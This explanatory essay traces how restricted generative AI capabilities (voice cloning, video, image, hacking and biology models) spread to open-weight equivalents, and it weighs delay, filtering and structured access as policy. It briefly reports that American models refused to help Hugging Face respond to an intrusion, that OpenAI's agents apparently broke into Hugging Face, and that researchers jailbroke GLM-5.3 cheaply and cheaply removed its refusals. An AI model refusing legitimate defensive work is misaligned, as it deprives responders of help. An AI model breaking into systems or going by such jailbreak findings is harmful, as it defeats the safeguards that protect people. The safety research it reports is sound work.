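Voice Engine turns text into speech that sounds like a particular person, using a single 15-second recording of that person's voice. OpenAI first developed it in late 2022. By September 2023 the company was using it for ChatGPT's spoken replies, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research*. OpenAI did not let users add their own voices.

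OpenAI showed its voice-cloning ability to the public on 29 March 2024 but said it would not release it widely yet. *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) cited the risk of impersonation, especially in an election year. OpenAI's few testing partners had to obtain the speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was synthetic. OpenAI also watermarked the audio, monitored its use, and urged banks to stop using voices to verify customers' identity.

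OpenAI has loosened these limits only slowly. Salama (2025), in *Updates for developers building with voice*, announced broader access in December 2025, but only for "eligible customers". OpenAI's documentation still listed that restriction in October 2026. A customer must upload a recording of the speaker reading a fixed consent sentence, and the voice must match the sample. This is a stronger check than the consent rule for faces in DALL-E 2, which relied largely on trust. Any customer can create a new voice from a written description, but OpenAI forbids descriptions that ask for a named person.

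Other companies were less cautious. Fortune (2024) reported that several start-ups already sold voice cloning when OpenAI presented Voice Engine, and that some of their products were open to the public. xAI now offers cloning from a clip of up to two minutes. In November 2023, before OpenAI's demonstration, the start-up Coqui published open weights for XTTS-v2, which copies a voice from about six seconds of speech. It is hard to judge whether XTTS-v2 fully matched Voice Engine, because outsiders could not test OpenAI's model.

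Misuse also came first for voice. Shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received automated calls in a synthetic version of President Biden's voice. The next month the US communications regulator made AI-generated voices in such calls illegal, according to Slator's *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual Generative Voice Engine*. A commentator for GZERO Media mentioned criminals who imitated children's voices in messages asking their parents for money. She thought such risks were already plain and didn't need a limited trial to discover them. These are individual cases and do not show how common voice fraud was.

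OpenAI's demonstration of Voice Engine therefore cannot have started the spread of voice cloning, and limiting access to the model could not stop it. The limits probably prevented some abuse of Voice Engine itself, but fraudsters could use other products. They also delayed some good uses. Doctors testing the model had used a video from a school project to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour.

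OpenAI kept Voice Engine restricted for more than two and a half years while competitors sold similar services, which also weakens the idea that competition forces developers to widen access. Competition may have affected DALL-E 2 more because ordinary users wanted it as a product, whereas OpenAI could sell ready-made voices to most of its customers without offering voice cloning.

### Sora and the open video models

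Video followed the image generators more closely. OpenAI showed Sora, which makes realistic video from text, in February 2024 and initially kept it as a research preview. OpenAI's *Sora system card* lists misuse of people's likeness and misleading or explicit videos among the risks. OpenAI's *Sora is here* (2024) announced access for paying ChatGPT users on 9 December 2024. The Associated Press's *OpenAI releases AI video generator Sora but limits how it depicts people* (2024) reported that most of them could not make videos of people at first. The feature most useful for deepfakes therefore stayed in a restricted preview after the rest of Sora was released.

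The Chinese company Tencent published an open video model, HunyuanVideo, that same month, about ten months after Sora's first showing. Another Chinese company, Alibaba, followed with Wan in early 2025. These models may not have been as good as Sora, but people with suitable hardware could fine-tune them and make realistic video in private. People who had downloaded Wan or HunyuanVideo could also keep using their copies after OpenAI closed Sora in April 2026.

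Kamachee and colleagues studied which open video models people used for sexual content. They searched Hugging Face for general-purpose video models from 2024 or later with more than 10,000 downloads in the month before 8 October 2025, and found ten families. One was Stability AI's Stable Video Diffusion, which first came out in November 2023 and so presumably qualified through a later version. They then looked through more than 50 websites, apps and chat groups for places where they could count search results, and chose six Reddit forums, Civitai, and the site that archives Civitai's models.

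Three of the forums were for AI images and videos in general and three were for sexual ones. Each had more than 100,000 members. The researchers searched for each model's name and common abbreviations and counted the results. On Civitai and the archive, they counted models with the adult-content filter on and off, and took the difference as the number of sexual ones. They also counted videos on Civitai by the model that made them. Each column below adds up to 100%, apart from rounding.

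| Model family | General forums | Sexual forums | Other models on Civitai and archive | Sexual models on Civitai and archive | Other videos on Civitai | Sexual videos on Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 15.8% | 40.1% | 41.2% | 62.0% | 90.6% | 94.1% |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 24.0% | 45.5% | 8.8% | 7.8% | No data | No data |
| HunyuanVideo | 8.7% | 6.0% | 23.7% | 15.9% | 3.3% | 4.9% |
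| LTX-Video | 10.9% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 5.9% | 6.1% | 1.0% |
| Six others together | 40.7% | 7.9% | 23.8% | 8.5% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

Sexual use was concentrated in a few models. Wan and Stable Video Diffusion together accounted for 86% of the mentions in the sexual forums, compared with 40% in the general ones. Wan was used for 94% of the sexual videos on Civitai, but also for 91% of the other videos there, so its share mostly reflects its popularity on the site.

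Kamachee and colleagues name four model families as disproportionately used for sexual content. The evidence is strongest for Wan, which had a larger share of the sexual material on all three measures. The other three did so on only one measure each, Stable Video Diffusion on Reddit, HunyuanVideo in videos, and LTX-Video among models on Civitai and the archive. Search results are also a crude measure, because one post can mention several models and "Cosmos", the name of one family, is an ordinary word.

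The study's main weakness is that it measures all sexual content, although its subject is sexual content made without consent. The researchers assumed the two go together, because searching directly for non-consensual videos would have raised legal and ethical problems. Some sexual videos are cartoons, and others show invented people or adults who consented. The researchers had the impression that none of the ten models leaned towards cartoons, but they could not check consent.

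Hawkins and colleagues found that, for still images, pornographic model variants were largely separate from those made to depict real people, which gives some reason to doubt the assumption. Users can combine them, so it may still be roughly right. But the study cannot establish how many of the videos harmed a real person, or which model did the most harm. It also leaves out videos made by animating an image generator's output, which Kamachee and colleagues consider a substantial share.

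Grok's video generator, whose weights xAI kept private, accounted for 12.7% of the mentions in the sexual forums but was more prominent in the general ones. The researchers collected these figures in November 2025, a month before the surge of sexualized Grok images on X.

The developers of the open models reported few precautions. Kamachee and colleagues read the technical reports and licences of all ten model families and wrote to every developer, but only CogVideoX's developer replied, and its reply was brief. No developer reported releasing its model in stages or training it to resist later misuse. Five of the ten licences prohibited non-consensual intimate imagery.

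Alibaba wrote, in one sentence, that it had filtered all of Wan's training data for sexual content. Wan's popularity in the sexual forums suggests that the filter was weak, that fine-tuning restored what it had removed, or both. Users abandoned Stable Diffusion 2.0 after Stability AI filtered its data, but Wan's case suggests that filtering does not always drive users away. A developer's statement that it filtered the data means little without details of how strict the filter was and how the model performs after fine-tuning.

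The Internet Watch Foundation's count of AI-generated abuse videos jumped in 2025, just after the release of HunyuanVideo and in the same year as the release of Wan. The timing is consistent with offenders using these models, but the count does not identify which models they used.

### Delay and harm

| Model | First shown | General access | Open equivalent | Documented misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
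| GPT-2 | February 2019 | November 2019 | August 2019 (OpenGPT-2) | Talk of spam and phishing, but little sign of action |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | November 2021 | July 2022 (BLOOM) | Spam and other abuse that OpenAI found on its own service |
| DALL-E 2 | April 2022 | September 2022 | August 2022 (Stable Diffusion) | Sexual images of real people and of children, mostly from open models |
| Voice Engine | March 2024 | None for cloning by October 2026 | Open cloning already existed (XTTS-v2, November 2023) | Fake political calls and family fraud, before OpenAI showed the model |
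| Sora | February 2024 | December 2024, with limits on depicting people | December 2024 (HunyuanVideo), if less capable | Sexual videos from open models, with consent unknown |

The time between a restricted model and its open equivalent was unpredictable. An open equivalent appeared less than five months after DALL-E 2 but more than two years after GPT-3. For voice cloning, it may have appeared before the restricted model was demonstrated.

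Cost explains some of the difference. Copying GPT-2 took about $50,000 worth of computing, whereas few organizations could afford to train a model as large as GPT-3. But Stable Diffusion cost several times as much to train as OpenGPT-2, and it still followed DALL-E 2 sooner than OpenGPT-2 followed GPT-2. Stable Diffusion's designers had most of the parts before DALL-E 2 appeared, and a company was eager to pay for the rest. In 2019, by contrast, several groups that could have published a copy of GPT-2 decided to wait.

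The speed of copying is a poor guide to harm. Anyone could download a model like GPT-2 within about six months, and almost no visible abuse followed. Harm seems to depend more on what an abuser gains from the model. A propagandist can already hire people to write text, and still needs an audience that believes it. A pupil who makes a fake nude of a classmate can do harm with one picture, and usually could not have made a convincing one by hand. Someone using a cloned voice needs to fool only one parent. Five cases are too few to confirm this explanation, and some abuse of text may have gone unnoticed, because synthetic text is harder to spot than a sexual image of somebody the viewer knows.

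Delaying a model's release reduces harm only while abusers lack a good substitute. Spammers already had human writers when OpenAI withheld GPT-2, and fraudsters had commercial voice cloners when it withheld Voice Engine. In early 2022, people who wanted realistic sexual images of a particular person had no equally good substitute for Stable Diffusion, so a later release would probably have spared some victims until then.

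## What the episode predicts for hacking and biological capabilities

Casper and colleagues wrote about Stable Diffusion in 2022 mainly as a warning about later systems. In their account, one developer proves that something can be done, which makes it easier for others to fund a copy, and eventually one of them publishes it. From then on, the least careful developer determines how wide access is, whatever the first one did. They asked what would happen when people copied video generators, stronger language models or AI agents in the same way.

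One proposal gives developers three principles. The first is to narrow a system's function, so that nobody can easily hack or fine-tune a harmless model into a harmful one. The second is to limit access, which can mean vetting users, filtering requests and keeping the method secret. Secrecy matters because a published method lets others get around every other limit. The third is to list the foreseeable harms and benefits of a release, including misuse by strangers, and argue that the benefits are greater.

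Narrowing the function is by far the hardest of these. Fine-tuning an open model costs little money, so hardly any general-purpose model would stay limited to a narrow function, and in 2022 nobody had a reliable way to build one that would. Secrecy about methods also has a drawback, since it shuts out independent researchers as well as imitators.

Casper and colleagues also criticized companies that want to build very powerful AI first so that they can control it responsibly. That plan works only if the leader stays ahead, and an open model followed DALL-E 2 in less than five months. If a company races to build a system and others copy it anyway, the company has made the danger arrive sooner and has not kept control of it.

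### Objections and replies

Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, where the essay appeared, challenged it on several grounds. One wrote that if OpenAI decided not to work on image generators, someone else would. Casper and colleagues replied that the outcome would have been different, because even a delay gives regulation and safety work more time. The events of 2022 partly support both views. Stable Diffusion's design and data predated DALL-E 2, so an open generator was coming anyway, but OpenAI's launch may well have affected when it came.

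The same reader compared the essay to rejecting film in the 1910s because it could spread propaganda. Another pointed out that people can forge money with Photoshop, and that a ban on broadly useful tools would have prevented most of the last century's progress. Casper and colleagues doubted that image generators would ever be as valuable as film. They liked the suggestion that generated diagrams could help with teaching, but thought a model trained on a narrower set of pictures would be enough. Their answer works only for uses a developer can foresee. Within a week of Stable Diffusion's release, people were using it for sketching and animation, which a diagram model could not have supported.

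A reader who preferred to regulate use suggested making sexual deepfakes a crime, and cited gene editing, where society restricts applications but leaves research fairly free. Casper and colleagues saw no conflict with their own view, but they thought the technical means to enforce such rules were missing, and that developers might have to hold back their most powerful models until those means existed. Relying on the law was also slow, since Britain's offence of creating sexual deepfakes took effect only in 2026. New criminal laws would add little against hacking, because breaking into other people's computers is already a crime in most countries and the attackers are often out of reach.

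The essay's first critic also complained that it did not measure the harm, and asked whether there were 100 victims a year. Casper and colleagues asked where that number came from and pointed to a 2019 study that had found about 15,000 deepfakes online. The study counted fakes made with older tools, not victims. The critic was right that the essay lacked measurements, but the figure of 100 was far too low if the later estimate of 1.2 million children in 11 countries in a single year is even roughly correct.

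### The chance that at least one developer publishes

The formula for the partners behind Stable Diffusion 1.5, $P = 1 - (1-p)^n$, also applies to rival developers, with $n$ as the number who can build a given system. If ten developers decide independently and each has a 10% chance of publishing, the chance that at least one does is 65%. The formula makes Casper and colleagues' argument precise, but the result depends heavily on the assumptions.

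| Assumption, with an average probability of 10% per able developer | Chance that at least one publishes |
|---|---|
| Ten developers decide independently | 65% |
| Only two developers are able to build it | 19% |
| Ten developers always make the same decision | 10% |
| Ten developers share a climate of opinion: half the time each publishes with a probability of 20%, otherwise none does | 45% |
| Nine of ten are very careful (1%) and one is not (91%) | 92% |
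| Ten developers would like to build it, but each has only a one-in-five chance of affording it | 18% |

Linking developers' release decisions lowers the chance that at least one of them will release a model. A shared rule or a strong professional norm can therefore help even if it makes no single developer more careful on average. Something like this happened with GPT-2 in 2019, when several groups that had replicated the model held back after talking to each other or to OpenAI.

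If developers decide independently, then for a given average chance of publishing, the chance that at least one publishes is lowest when all are equally careful. So 65% is a minimum, and one reckless company can raise the chance to nearly 100% even if the other nine are careful.

High costs reduce the number of developers who can copy a model, but usually only for a time. Suppose three companies can afford to copy it and each has a 10% chance of publishing its version in any given year. The chance that at least one has published is 27% after one year and 61% after three, even if no new company joins them. Falling costs would speed this up. The formula therefore predicts that high costs will delay the spread of a capability but not prevent it permanently.

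The episode does not show whether publishing is a mistake, but *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains how it can be one even when all the developers want what is best for everyone. If each developer estimates the value of a release with some error, the one who overestimates it most is the most likely to publish, so a harmful release can happen even if most of them judge it correctly. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position give weight to what the others think before acting alone. The argument also applies in reverse, because if any one developer could block a good release, the most pessimistic would decide.

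### Where images may be a poor guide

How many developers can copy a capability, and how much harm follows, depends on features that differ between images, hacking and biology.

| | Images | Hacking | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of training a comparable model | Hundreds of thousands of dollars | Far more, though several companies can pay | The same as for hacking, if a general language model is enough |
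| Leaving the knowledge out of the training data | Possible, but many users rejected the result | Difficult, because the skill comes with ordinary programming | Promising, because few users need the knowledge |
| From output to harm | The picture itself does the harm | The attacker still needs a target and a way in | The attacker needs materials, laboratory skill and time |
| Value of a delay to defenders | Small, since a likely victim can hardly prepare | Large, if they repair software in time | Small if it lasts months, larger if it lasts years |
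| Behaviour when stakes are higher | Little coordination in 2022 | State testing and restricted previews, but also open release | Stricter safeguards and testing before some releases |

The delay before open release matters most for policy. A few more months without Stable Diffusion would have spared some people harm during that time, but would not have protected them afterwards. With hacking capabilities, if defenders use a similar delay to repair software, the repairs keep protecting people after it ends.

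### Hacking: a restricted model and nine weeks' head start

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. A hacker needs to find a flaw in software, called a vulnerability, and then build an exploit, which uses the flaw to do something the owner did not allow. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model's skill at exploits worried Anthropic most. The model could turn flaws into building blocks and combine them into a complete attack.

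Anthropic gave the model to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. Its members included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organizations got access, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Anthropic offered them $100 million worth of free use and gave $4 million to organizations that maintain open-source software. The aim was to let defenders fix their code before a similar model became widely available. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, calls this differential access. DALL-E 2's preview had no such purpose, because its first users could test the model but could not protect anyone from fake pictures.

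The same article reports that Anthropic had not trained the model on security tasks. The model's hacking skill came from training in coding, reasoning and working autonomously. This makes data filtering much less promising than it was for images. Stability AI could remove nudes from its training data and still have a model that drew landscapes, but a developer who removed everything useful for hacking would probably end up with a model that programmed poorly.

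In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), an independent tester, called the model a step up over earlier ones. It was the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulation has no active defenders, so completing it does not show that the model could take over a well-protected company's network.

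Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (11 June 2026) combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits, into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also from April, was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had found the two models about equal, partly because they used results for an earlier version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored near the maximum on the older tests.

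Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws. Records of serious flaws from 21 notable organizations were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing had also paid for a lot of extra searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports two studies in which small open models reproduced most of the flaw analyses Anthropic had showcased. Analysing a known flaw is easier than finding an unknown one in a large program, so those studies do not show that the small models were as useful to an attacker.

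The restriction on this class of model lasted nine weeks. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against misuse for hacking, and kept the weights private.

### What defenders did with the time

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Glasswing members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But a known flaw is still dangerous until maintainers fix it and users install the fix.

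Some companies with access described large gains, according to Epoch AI. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, claimed that the leading models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of penetration testing (simulated attacks on one's own systems) in under three weeks. Palo Alto Networks and the internet company Cloudflare both noted that Mythos Preview could combine minor flaws into a serious attack, which helped them decide which minor flaws to fix. These gains are in finding and ranking flaws. It is unclear how many of the flaws maintainers had repaired by June, and a delay helps defenders less if repairs take longer than the delay.

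### How soon an open model followed

Some writers thought from the start that restricting Mythos Preview would achieve little. Lawfare pointed to Kimi 2.5, an open Chinese model released in late January 2026. An independent evaluation had found it competitive with leading closed models on structured security tasks about two months after the first of those models came out. But it was worse at finding and exploiting flaws, the skills that made Mythos Preview unusual, so its results supported these writers' view less than they seemed to.

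AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured the gap more systematically by comparing two open models with earlier closed ones on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks. The better open model was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. It performed like closed models from four to seven months earlier, whereas open models from most of 2025 had trailed by six to ten months. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, also placed GLM-5.2 level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. AISI estimated that one long attack simulation cost $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 for closed models that performed similarly.

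On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had deliberately trained to find vulnerabilities. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai said it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its protections, and would give selected security partners access in the meantime. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, who believed that no Chinese laboratory had publicly delayed a release on safety grounds before.

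If Z.ai kept to its schedule, the weights came out around 28 August, 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The gap between DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion was 138 days. The similarity is partly a coincidence, but the Mythos case shows that much higher training costs need not make the gap much longer.

Whether GLM-5.3 counts as an open equivalent depends on the skill. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, reports Anthropic's test results. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. On a second set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% and Mythos Preview on 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had scored zero. The differences between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview are small enough to be due to chance.

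GLM-5.3 is further behind in broader comparisons. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, ranks it first among open models on Epoch AI's index, at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August, closed models reached that level in January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that in October the security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but it was still behind the leading models. By December 2026, an open model had roughly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits, but none was known to have matched it across the whole range of hacking skills.

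Z.ai's own figures make its model look stronger. The company reported that GLM-5.3 beat both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test called CyberGym, but Epoch AI had already judged that the test's scores essentially no longer separated the best models.

Closed models have meanwhile become more capable. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had solved its hardest simulated network in every completed run. That network has stronger protections than The Last Ones, and AISI did not deliberately plant a way in. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. AISI switched the safeguards off for the test, so ordinary users could not expect the same help. If open models keep trailing closed ones by four to seven months, one could reach this level by the middle of 2027.

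### Safeguards, attacks and the reaction of governments

Z.ai said that it had trained GLM-5.3 to refuse malicious tasks and had added systems to screen requests, but the screening protects only the version that Z.ai hosts. Fasano and colleagues got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts using simple techniques, whereas the same attempts failed against Anthropic's protected models. Vonk estimates that removing the refusals altogether costs about $1,200. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had reason to show that its own caution was justified, so these figures need independent checks. But AISI had also found that safeguards barely hindered it when it tested earlier open models, and Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the published weights.

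The effect on real attacks is less clear. Axios reported in August that open-source AI agents had taken part in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. In October so many critical flaws became public that people spoke of "Black October". Lambert (2026), a researcher who had long defended open models, reconsidered his position in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* Six months earlier, *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, had called much of the alarm misguided, though it conceded that an open model as good as Mythos Preview would be a harder case. A wave of disclosures is poor evidence of harm from open models in particular, because defenders disclose flaws to repair them, and closed models find them too.

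Open models have also helped defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face investigated with the open model GLM-5.2 because the American models it tried had refused to help. Filters often fail to distinguish people responding to an attack from people planning one.

Governments reacted much earlier than they had to image generators. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, urged organizations to prepare at once for AI models specialized in attacks (Fadilpašić (2026), in *'Act now'*). American and British agencies tested the leading models within weeks or months, but testing a model does not give governments control over it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing closed models did not yet appear to cover open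 ones.

The higher stakes also made developers more careful than those of 2022. Anthropic gave defenders access to Mythos first, and *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing a similarly limited release. Z.ai waited two weeks before releasing its model openly, but the least careful release still determined what anyone could download.

### Biology: knowledge that a model may not need

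A developer can more plausibly keep dangerous knowledge out of a model in biology than in hacking, because most people never ask a chatbot about dangerous viruses and would not miss the answers. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, and for some of them they filtered text relevant to biological threats out of the training data. The filtered models did as well as the others on unrelated subjects.

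The filtered models withstood attempts to restore the missing knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about biological threats. That was more than ten times what earlier protections, added after the main training, had withstood. Restoring a body of technical knowledge takes far more material than teaching an image model a new subject, which often takes only a handful of pictures.

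Casper and his co-authors pointed out that a filtered model can still use dangerous information if somebody puts it in the prompt or connects the model to a search tool. Their models were also small by current standards, and a larger one might work out some of the missing facts from the biology it does know. Filtering also does little while people can download a capable unfiltered model, as they could with Stable Diffusion 1.5.

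OpenAI assumed that somebody would fine-tune gpt-oss for harm, so it did this itself before releasing the open language models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the study. The researchers trained one version on biology tasks with access to a web browser and another on hacking challenges, then compared the results with those of other open and closed models.

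Even these versions did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company rated below its "high" level of danger in both fields. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss may have added slightly to what people could do in biology. OpenAI considered this when deciding to publish the weights. This was a much better test than Stable Diffusion received in 2022, because it covered what users could do to the model after release. Its weakness is that it used existing open models as the standard of comparison. If every developer may go slightly beyond the best open model, small increases that each look harmless can add up to a dangerous one.

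How much a model helps an untrained person is still uncertain and depends on whether researchers test knowledge or laboratory work. Zhang and colleagues found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) that novices with language models were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices without them.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a laboratory study in which 153 novices were randomly given either the internet alone or the internet and language models, and attempted a series of tasks modelled on work with viruses. Of those with models, 5.2% completed the core series, compared with 6.6% of those without. Those percentages correspond to about four people and five people, so the study could not have detected a moderate effect on completion. The group with models did somewhat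 better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant.

Carrying out a model's instructions is thus much harder than reading them, which gives biology a protection that sexual images never had. However, the laboratory study used models from mid-2025, and those of December 2026 are much stronger. A stronger model may give novices better advice about failed experiments, where they most need help, but it still cannot supply the materials or the practical skill.

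A software company can sometimes repair a flaw in days, but biological defenses, such as developing a vaccine, stockpiling protective equipment or getting every seller of synthetic DNA to check its orders, take months or years. A five-month delay would therefore help less against biological attacks than against hacking. But a successful biological attack could kill so many people that even a small chance of one may justify restrictions that would be excessive for image generators. Anthropic reasoned this way in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons.

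### What people propose to do

The most drastic proposal is not to build the capability. Casper and colleagues wanted researchers to cut back on advanced, general models, unless the capability is coming soon anyway and the only choice is between a safer and a more dangerous version. They said they were not asking for government bans. They saw the first developers as the best target for regulators because these companies are few, rich and hard to replace. The US Federal Trade Commission can order a company to change its products, but they noted that it usually acts after the harm, and often because the company broke a promise to its customers.

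In the simple model, one developer's restraint matters most when few others can build the same thing. If there are two capable developers, each with a 10% chance of publishing, the chance that at least one publishes falls from 19% to 10% when one withdraws. If there are ten, it falls only from 65% to 61%. Restraint may also slow the others down, because someone else then has to produce the proof of concept. In hacking, restraint would be very expensive, because a company would have to stop improving its programming models, which are among its most useful products.

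*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) made the general case for limiting people to hosted access. The approach worked well for DALL-E 2, and with Mythos Preview it gave defenders a head start. But it disadvantages those who are not given early access. Apple and Microsoft could search their code with the best available model in April, while a small software firm had to wait until June and then use a model whose safeguards could refuse legitimate requests.

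Open release after testing would keep more of the benefits of openness, including research that needs the weights. But testing protects people only if the developer is prepared to act on a bad result. OpenAI found little added danger in gpt-oss and published it. Z.ai found that GLM-5.3 was very good at hacking and planned to publish it two weeks later, too soon for most organizations to repair much. Because a test before release is the last chance to stop, it has to include fine-tuning, as OpenAI's did, and should preferably involve outsiders with no stake in the launch.

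Even with these measures, better defences are needed because restricted capabilities tend to spread. AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as time to prepare, and hopes that organizations will use it to get basic security right and adopt defensive AI tools. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that open models can themselves provide much of this defence, and that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI told The Next Web that this was overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week and a hospital cannot adapt that fast. On that view, a delay should be long enough for hospitals and other slow-moving organizations to install fixes, not only the large technology companies that received Mythos Preview first.
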